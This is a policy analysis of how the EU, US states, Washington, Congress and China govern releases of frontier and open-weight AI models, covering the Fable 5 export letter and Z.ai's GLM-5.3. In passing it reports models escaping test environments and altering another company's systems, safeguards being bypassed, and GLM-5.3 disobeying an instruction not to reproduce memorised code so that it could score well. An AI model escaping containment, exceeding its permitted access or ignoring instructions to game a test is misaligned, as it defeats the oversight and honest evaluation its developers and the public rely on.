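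The European approach suits open weights better in principle, because it allows someone outside the company to intervene before publication. It also requires more of officials, who need staff able to fine-tune a frontier model, secure computers for the work, and enough confidence in the results to stop a release on a deadline. The AI Office's first requests were for documents, so it has not yet shown that it could test a model and act on the results in the few days before a release.

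Disclosure is cheaper and easier to enforce, and it leaves less room for officials to favour or punish particular companies. It also gives journalists, researchers and customers something to check. Its effect depends on whether they notice a problem while the developer can still respond. SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day it releases the model, which is too late if the release includes the weights.

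Both systems would improve if developers submitted their reports some weeks before publishing a model's weights. The timetable for closed models could stay the same. Officials would need time to read the reports and object, but not a general power to license models. Such a delay seems practical, because UK AISI and CAISI managed to test Kimi K3's hacking ability in the days before its weights were due for release.

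### What open-source developers object to

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that a developer should not be held responsible for what strangers do with its work. People do not usually sue the maker of a hammer after a burglary, but the comparison is weaker for a model that its developer has tested and found able to break into company networks unaided. These laws require a developer to take reasonable precautions, or to describe those it has taken, before an open release, which is its last chance to do so. None of them makes it automatically responsible for every crime committed with its model.

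Cost is a better objection. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and outside evaluators over billions in revenue, but a university or non-profit cannot. The American laws deal with this by putting their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The AI Act has no such exemption for systemic-risk models, so a public research consortium that trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations and gave it away would have much the same duties as Google. Few such groups can afford training on that scale, and an organisation that can spend tens of millions of dollars on training can probably afford some testing. But training keeps getting cheaper, so more small groups will cross the threshold unless the Commission raises it.

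Developers can also exclude the EU from their licences. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2's image-reading models and for Llama 4 withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company still builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company can become the model's provider. It would then be responsible for a model it did not train and may not fully understand. The rule closes a loophole, but it also shifts the work of compliance from a rich developer to a customer less able to do it.

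Some supporters of open models accept rules in principle but doubt that they will affect the releases that matter most. A laboratory in Hangzhou or Beijing can publish weights from a server outside the EU, and Europeans will download them within hours. If the AI Office restrained only companies with European customers, it might delay the more careful developers while others released their models. The Commission has sent its questions to Chinese companies too, but it has much less leverage over a developer that only wants to give its model away than over one that wants to sell API access to European businesses.

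## 2026: Washington holds back closed models and exempts open ones

No federal law requires American developers to get government approval before releasing a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless held back closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It sent Anthropic a letter about export licences and made a request to OpenAI. In August, officials reportedly told companies that the government's new review programme would exclude open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

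### From voluntary tests to an executive order

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers to test their models before release. The agreements were voluntary, like those OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024.

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*,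 allows up to 30 days.

The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If the model will be covered, the developer can give the government early access and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model next to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

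Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Keeping the tests secret has some advantages, since developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have never seen. But developers also could not work out for themselves whether a model was over the limit, and the public could not check the answer. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would not be covered.

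Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the programme to create a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The order does not mention open weights, but its timetable suits closed models better. The 30 days come before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, a natural step for a company that can widen access gradually. A developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone at once, unless it adds a private stage first.

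### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government imposed a binding restriction. A letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, which the company had released to the public, or to its more capable relative, Mythos 5. The requirement applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

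Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It therefore switched off both models for everyone by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reconstructs the background from press reports. A security researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the NSA had verified the problem.

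Anthropic thought the problem was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration it saw had turned up a few simple, known flaws of a kind that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a trick that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

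This argument was about marginal risk, and it was reasonable if Anthropic described the evidence correctly. Outsiders could not check this because the letter gave no details of the government's concern. No one had decided in advance how serious a flaw must be before a company has to withdraw a model. Anthropic objected that a narrow trick would be enough to remove almost any leading model from the market. But it also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

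The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Lawfare. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions cited in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

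It is also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable's users receive answers to their questions, but never the weights or the code. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It could reply that a foreign company might ask Fable millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But under the department's own rules, the mere possibility of gaining access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

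Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that Anthropic had won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and users began to regain access to Fable on 1 July. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

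### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. The request needed no legal basis, and OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen what could happen to a company whose model worried officials.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal basis | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI's testing agreements | Consent | Each developer | Five developers covered |
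| 2 June | Executive order on advanced AI | The president's authority over federal agencies | The NSA director decides which models are covered, and developers decide whether to take part | A voluntary framework, still unpublished when companies discussed it in August |
| 12 June | Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law, on a disputed reading | The Commerce Department | Controls withdrawn on 30 June |
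| 26 June | Request about GPT-5.6 | None | The White House asked and OpenAI agreed | A limited release |

Anthropic could withdraw Fable in one evening because it controlled access to the model. The same letter could not have recalled an open release.

### The August exemption

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, during a wave of strong open models from China. Some officials in Washington considered restricting such models, and Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned the government against broad restrictions.

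On 4 August White House officials met technology companies to discuss the review framework called for in the June order. Two news organisations, citing anonymous sources, reported that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, but they described the exemption differently.

*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, is about models from Chinese developers. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a general exemption. Its three sources said that the government would review the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models as a category.

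The two accounts are compatible, since a general exemption would cover Chinese models too. Both indicate that officials told companies they would leave Chinese open models out of the review. American open models are probably exempt as well, but this is less certain because it depends mainly on Politico's sources. The White House had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check its wording or how it defined an open model.

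The exemption removed no legal duty, because no developer had to submit a model, but it may still matter in practice. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), published by Tech Policy Press, describes the review as voluntary "in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate have reason to fear export controls. A company that plans to publish its weights avoids much of that pressure.

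The exemption also matters only for open models that are very good at hacking, because weaker ones would fall below the NSA's threshold anyway. Officials could therefore have relied on the threshold to spare nearly all open models, and kept the option of reviewing the first one to cross it. Based on UK AISI's estimate of the lag, they might have faced that decision soon.

### Arguments for and against the exemption

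At a security conference in Las Vegas, Cairncross said open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American open-source models. He also opposed formal regulation in general, arguing that any rules would be out of date within 48 hours. That is a good reason not to write a particular test score into law, but a weaker reason to exempt open models, because the June order already lets officials update the tests and the threshold as the technology changes.

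Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models improve security. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the Nvidia industry letter he shared, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that later changes are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to find flaws and practise against realistic attacks.

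Hugging Face's use of open models against OpenAI's agents in July supports them. The Manhattan Institute recounts that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help. The example shows that defenders can need an open model, but not that officials should avoid testing one before its release, since GLM-5.2 would have been just as useful after a 30-day review.

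Other supporters doubt that a review would prevent much harm. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points to the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, and adds that foreign open models would remain available even if Washington restricted American ones. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that such restrictions would lead countries wanting their own AI to build on Chinese models. These are strong objections to a ban but apply less to a short test, although a developer would reasonably worry that the test might turn into a request to withhold the weights.

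Amodei instead wanted compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company would gain if its open competitors faced more scrutiny, but it would face the same reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also opposed the exemption.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open models as a class but thinks developers who publish weights should still have to reduce risks. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of a set-up mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If officials had reason to examine 1.1, it is hard to see why they should be less interested in 1.2 because its weights would be public. According to security researchers, Kimi K3 had also escaped from a test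 environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

A government review could remove an open model's refusals before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would answer the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also remove a closed model's safety features by fine-tuning it or distilling it into another model. MacCarthy understates the difference, since a company that offers fine-tuning can watch what customers do and refuse them.

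MacCarthy also mentions an open Chinese model, stripped of its safeguards, that answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic. The answer may have been wrong or useless, and a test before release could establish whether it was.

### Why export controls fit closed models better

The Fable case might suggest that Commerce could use the same tool on an open release. There are legal and practical obstacles.

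Export controls depend on a sender who can refuse to send something. The company that runs a closed model is the sender, and it can refuse individual users. The legal weakness is that a model's answer to a question may not count as an export.

The legal position is almost the reverse for weights. Weights are the technology itself, so giving them to a foreigner probably counts as a release under export law, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, partly because the Constitution protects free access to information. Publishing the weights therefore tends to exempt them from the controls. It also means there is no single sender, because anyone with a copy can pass it on.

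Commerce might try to act before publication by sending Heron's developer a letter while the weights were still private. Posting them on a public website would then give foreigners access to them without a licence. The developer could reply that the government was using export law to prevent a publication that the same law protects. Some commenters had already told NTIA in 2024 that the First Amendment covers publishing weights, so the case would probably end up in court.

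President Biden's administration had avoided this conflict. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, created an export control category, 4E091, for the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for excluding every model whose weights were public. A company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to release them to the whole world. A licence is of little use, though, once everyone has the file. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, so when Commerce acted against Fable a year later, its list of controlled items had no entry for model weights.

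Export law does even less about Chinese models, because nothing leaves the United States when Moonshot publishes weights from Beijing. To keep Kimi K3 out of the country, officials would need a power over imports, such as the one in Executive Order 13873, which covers technology from foreign adversaries. They might also use sanctions, but the law behind most American sanctions protects "informational materials", and a company that wanted to download the weights could argue that the weights qualify.

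Just Security explains that even a lawful control would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of their users. It would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Chips, cloud services and hosting sites

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Most of these chokepoints come before a model is built or after its weights are released.

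Chips are the earliest point of control. The R Street Institute, which opposed the action against Fable, argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track, such as equipment with serial numbers. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most powerful chips. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot also had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Amodei wants the government to block chip shipments to China and stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres elsewhere.

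A chip shortage can delay a dangerous open model by weeks or years, depending on how efficiently the developer trains it. It also delays harmless models just as much. Chip controls influence who can train a powerful model, but they don't stop anyone who trains one from publishing it.

Access to closed models is another possible point of control over open releases. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. If he is right, a closed developer may be able to slow the next open model by catching people who collect millions of answers from its own. Closed developers already have a commercial reason to do this, because they want to stop competitors from copying their work.

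After a model is published, the government can pressure the companies that store and run it. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These companies are American or operate in the United States, so a federal ban could apply to them. By August, proposals in Washington included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

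How well this would work depends partly on a model's size. If Heron has 100 billion parameters and each takes two bytes, the model needs about 200 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most users would have to rent servers, and a cloud company could refuse to run the model for them. But people often compress models. At half a byte per parameter, Heron would need about 50 gigabytes, which fits in an expensive desktop machine, so users could run it without a cloud company.

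MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that an American ban would stop honest companies while criminals abroad kept downloading models. MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that criminals can still get. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and less attractive to ordinary users. Like takedowns from Hugging Face, it would probably deter casual misusers more than determined ones.

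Hosting companies could help curb misuse of open models without a ban. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for abandoning export controls that fail, argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. A cloud company that runs Heron for customers can look for signs of an attack and close accounts, much as a closed model's developer can. This restores some control over part of an open model's use without limiting who may publish one.

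None of these chokepoints replaces a decision before release. An order to Hugging Face would also need a finding that a particular model was too dangerous, and the August exemption excluded open models from the review most likely to produce such a finding.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes measures that include internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

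The accord could still affect some open releases. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published weights, and an outside auditor might question a decision to publish before the weights were out. But no Chinese developer signed, and an auditor who disagreed with a company could not overrule it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its commitments could put the public at risk.

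Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies days earlier, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members. On 5 November the Justice Department added its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

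The Force brings together officials who could coordinate a response to a dangerous open model. Bessent had threatened sanctions, for example, and the NSA's tests could inform Clayton's advice. Congress has not given the president the power to license models, and a new committee does not change that. By the end of November, there was no public sign that the administration had reversed the August exemption.

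Bessent's more ambitious proposal was an independent AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms help regulate their own industry. Companies would have a large say in safety reviews. That might bring in people who understand the models, but developers of closed models could also use the regulator to hinder developers of open ones, or vice versa.

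### Bills that would require tests before release

Only Congress could clearly give a federal body the power to stop a release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about LLaMA in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not release a covered model without taking part in the testing program, and would have to hand over information such as code and weights on request. Releasing a model without taking part would bring fines of at least $1 million a day.

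The bill, as introduced, would require testing but would not require a model to pass. Heron's developer could cooperate fully, get a worrying result and still publish the model. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent oversight system, and Congress would have to decide later whether that system should include a power to refuse release.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar developers from going ahead with systems above 10^25 operations until a federal safety and review process was working. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a new cabinet-level department to write rules and review models. The bill's threshold matches the EU's and would likewise miss some strong models that are trained efficiently. The bill would largely not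 reach developers in China.

Anthropic also drafted a bill, and Politico obtained the confidential text in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that officials could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise the draft. A specific number at least lets people debate where the limit should be. But as with any outcome threshold, officials would have to predict the damage, and a developer could dispute their forecast with its own.

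Amodei published a broader outline on 30 November. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test advanced models, and the government could block any model it judged unsafe. Evaluators would also work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that followed the rules could still be sued for harm it caused.

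Applied to open models, this proposal would give an outside body the final decision on publication, which the voluntary arrangements do not. It would also suit Anthropic, which publishes no weights and already does some of what it proposes. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) thought the proposal was too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

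The November elections improved the prospects of such a law. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join all the Democrats. Trump could then veto it. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

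Wiblin thinks the most likely measures are those that both parties already support, such as better protection against the theft of weights and stricter controls on chip exports to China. Congress could also attach AI rules to spending bills that the president needs. Neither theft protection nor export controls would determine when a developer may publish weights.

A federal law could also weaken existing rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, released in June, that would create a national framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. If it displaced disclosure laws such as California's without requiring tests, outsiders might know less about an open model before its release than they do now.

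### The Manhattan Institute's exchange

The Manhattan Institute's October proposal is the only one of these plans designed to produce more open releases. It would offer antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled, independently evaluated open releases. Leading AI companies have already asked Congress for that protection so that they can cooperate against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models.

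The schedule is meant to solve a commercial problem. American companies publish weights when it suits them, so a business that builds on one open model cannot be sure there will be another. Chinese developers release strong models more regularly and on easier terms. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models came with one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American models. Chinese models also accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

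The institute sees this as a security risk as well as a loss of business. It cites a 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden weakness in an open model. But users cannot easily rule one out, and they would not have to try if they had a good American alternative.

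A model released under this scheme would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal its developer's secrets. The institute admits that few models may meet all three conditions. The first two conflict. If a company waited until Chinese developers had caught up, it could publish with little added risk, but its model would no longer be better than theirs. If it published sooner, it would give everyone abilities that no open model had.

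An American model could avoid this difficulty by being better at ordinary work but no better at causing harm. Filtering the training data might achieve that for biological threats, but probably not for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill.

The evaluators would therefore have to say how much extra hacking ability is acceptable in return for American models that people want to use. They would also face pressure to decide quickly from companies that had promised a release by a certain date, and perhaps from officials who wanted to compete with China. The exchange would be safer if a company kept its antitrust protection when it missed a release date because the evaluators had found a real danger.

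## August to November 2026: a Chinese developer delays its weights, and Chinese standards address open release

On 14 August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a powerful model, but kept its weights private for the time being and voluntarily tested it before publishing them. Ten days earlier, White House officials had reportedly told technology companies that their review programme would exempt open-weight models from such testing.

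### Why Z.ai held back the weights

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which CAISI had called probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. All the improvement came from further training, mostly on long tasks in simulated workspaces. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that hacking ability developed "faster than we expected" during this training.

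Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks so that it would get better at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model also improved surprisingly in its ability to turn flaws into working attacks. The two skills are closely related, so a developer that trains for one should expect some improvement in the other and plan its safety tests before training begins.

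Z.ai said it was delaying the weights to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Selected launch partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks.

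Most of the safeguards Z.ai listed work only on its own service. Only the training to refuse is part of the model itself.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. But Z.ai never suggested that it might keep the weights private for good. It presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai announced the publication date together with the delay, which made it harder to act on a bad test result because doing so would have meant breaking a public promise.

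### Z.ai's own hacking scores

At the launch, Z.ai published the results of three hacking tests. Reuters reported them alongside the figures Z.ai gave for Mythos 5, and noted that nobody had independently verified them.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
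| ExploitGym | Complete as many of 869 attack-building tasks as it can in two hours, then in six | 29, then 39 | 105, then 130 | 181, then 247 |

GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym by about ten tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, so the two models effectively tied. On the tests of building attacks, GLM-5.3 was far behind Mythos 5 but more than twice as good as GLM-5.2. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai acknowledged this pattern. The pattern is fairly reassuring because a defender mainly needs to find and fix flaws, while an attacker also has to exploit them.

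The comparison with Mythos 5 is less exact than the table suggests. The model card attributes the same figures to Fable 5, the version of the model that Anthropic offers to the public. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, adds that Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3 and two other Chinese models as models it ran on ExploitGym, so the figures for American models on that test must come from elsewhere. Z.ai also calculated the hours from each model's typical speed instead of using clock time, partly to avoid penalising a model for running on a slow server.

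### The evaluation and the licence

According to noze, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the launch and three days before the deadline. Other reports, including one by IlSoftware.it, put the delay at about two weeks. OpenAI took nine months to fully release GPT-2, a far weaker model.

Z.ai evaluated the model with security partners it had vetted. Press reports of the launch do not mention a state body among the evaluators. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights became public.

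The model card describes in some detail how Z.ai measured GLM-5.3's abilities, including the number of tasks, the software around the model, the time limits and the steps taken to stop the model from looking up answers. But it contains no refusal rates, findings from the security partners or results for a version fine-tuned to be more dangerous. OpenAI had published results for such a version of gpt-oss a year earlier. Z.ai might have run the same kind of test privately. Without the missing results, outsiders could see how capable GLM-5.3 was but not why Z.ai considered it safe to publish.

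Z.ai also released a list of software flaws, which eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* calls its Security Disclosure Ledger. Working with security teams in China, the company had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that 53 of the flaws were public at the launch. Z.ai kept the rest secret while it notified the projects. This was useful defensive work, but volunteers maintain many open-source projects and cannot fix hundreds of flaws in 11 days. Once the weights were released, others could use the same model to look for the remaining flaws.

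The delay may not have covered the whole GLM-5.3 family. When *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* was published, Z.ai had not yet released the main model's weights, but it had already released those of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with about 320 billion parameters. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the main model 94,403 times, according to noze. If a developer delays only its largest model, the delay may not apply to the model that most people will use.

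Flash came under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model. The main model's licence is nearly the same but has one extra condition. According to noze, if a company sells access to the model as a service and its group has revenue of more than $10 billion in any 12 months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The condition does not apply to companies that build GLM-5.3 into their own products.

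In practice the condition concerns cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It could do some good if Z.ai required these companies to watch for misuse. It could also let Z.ai hinder its biggest competitors in selling access to GLM-5.3. Criminals and smaller hosts can use the model without any review.

### What outsiders found after the release

CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the best American models. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, while some of those American models were available only to vetted users, as Kumari (2026) points out in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

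Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April. Kumari reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

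This is reasonably consistent with Z.ai's own table, although GLM-5.3 trailed there by 24 percentage points on the same benchmark. Z.ai compared it with Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, and gave credit for partial progress towards an attack, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% in July, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. Together, the three sets of results suggest that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, the April model, but not with Mythos 5.

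Anthropic also had people work with the models. In one session, a researcher spent less than an hour guiding GLM-5.3. Over about a day, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

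Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's conclusion that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" partly reflects the fact that no developer can enforce safeguards on an open model. Its findings about the model's abilities are more trustworthy, because CAISI had reached broadly similar ones and Anthropic had no commercial reason to show that a cheaper model nearly equalled its own.

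Tom's Hardware also objects that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. Even at one byte per parameter, the 753-billion-parameter model needs about 750 gigabytes of memory. But an attacker can rent a large enough machine, or use Flash, which needs less than half as much memory.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported further tests of GLM-5.3 in late October. Its researchers put the published model through 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a somewhat different test, according to The Straits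 Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment on Irregular's findings.

Irregular's other tests give a reason to distrust some hacking scores. The researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts they examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped it, which the rules of that test did not forbid. But when the researchers told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach the right answer.

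CyberGym tests models on known flaws, so a model that recalls a program from training can score well without being equally good at finding new flaws. Z.ai cut GLM-5.3 off from most of the internet during the test, but that does not remove what the model learned in training. Irregular had seen closed models recall programs too, so the scores of GLM-5.3's rivals may also be too high. Recall does not explain all of GLM-5.3's performance, since it found unknown flaws in Anthropic's browser session.

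UK AISI's estimate of the lag implied that an open model comparable to Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November, and GLM-5.3 arrived at the early end of that window. In the meantime, the defenders Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Their head start ended when Z.ai published the weights, on a date it alone had chosen.

### Chinese law regulates the service before the weights

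China regulates chatbots more closely than the United States does. Its main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images or other content to the public in mainland China.

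A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. Officials have interpreted this to cover most public chatbots, and in practice a company needs their acceptance before it launches one. The tests mostly check a model's answers for content such as political subversion, discrimination or false information. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

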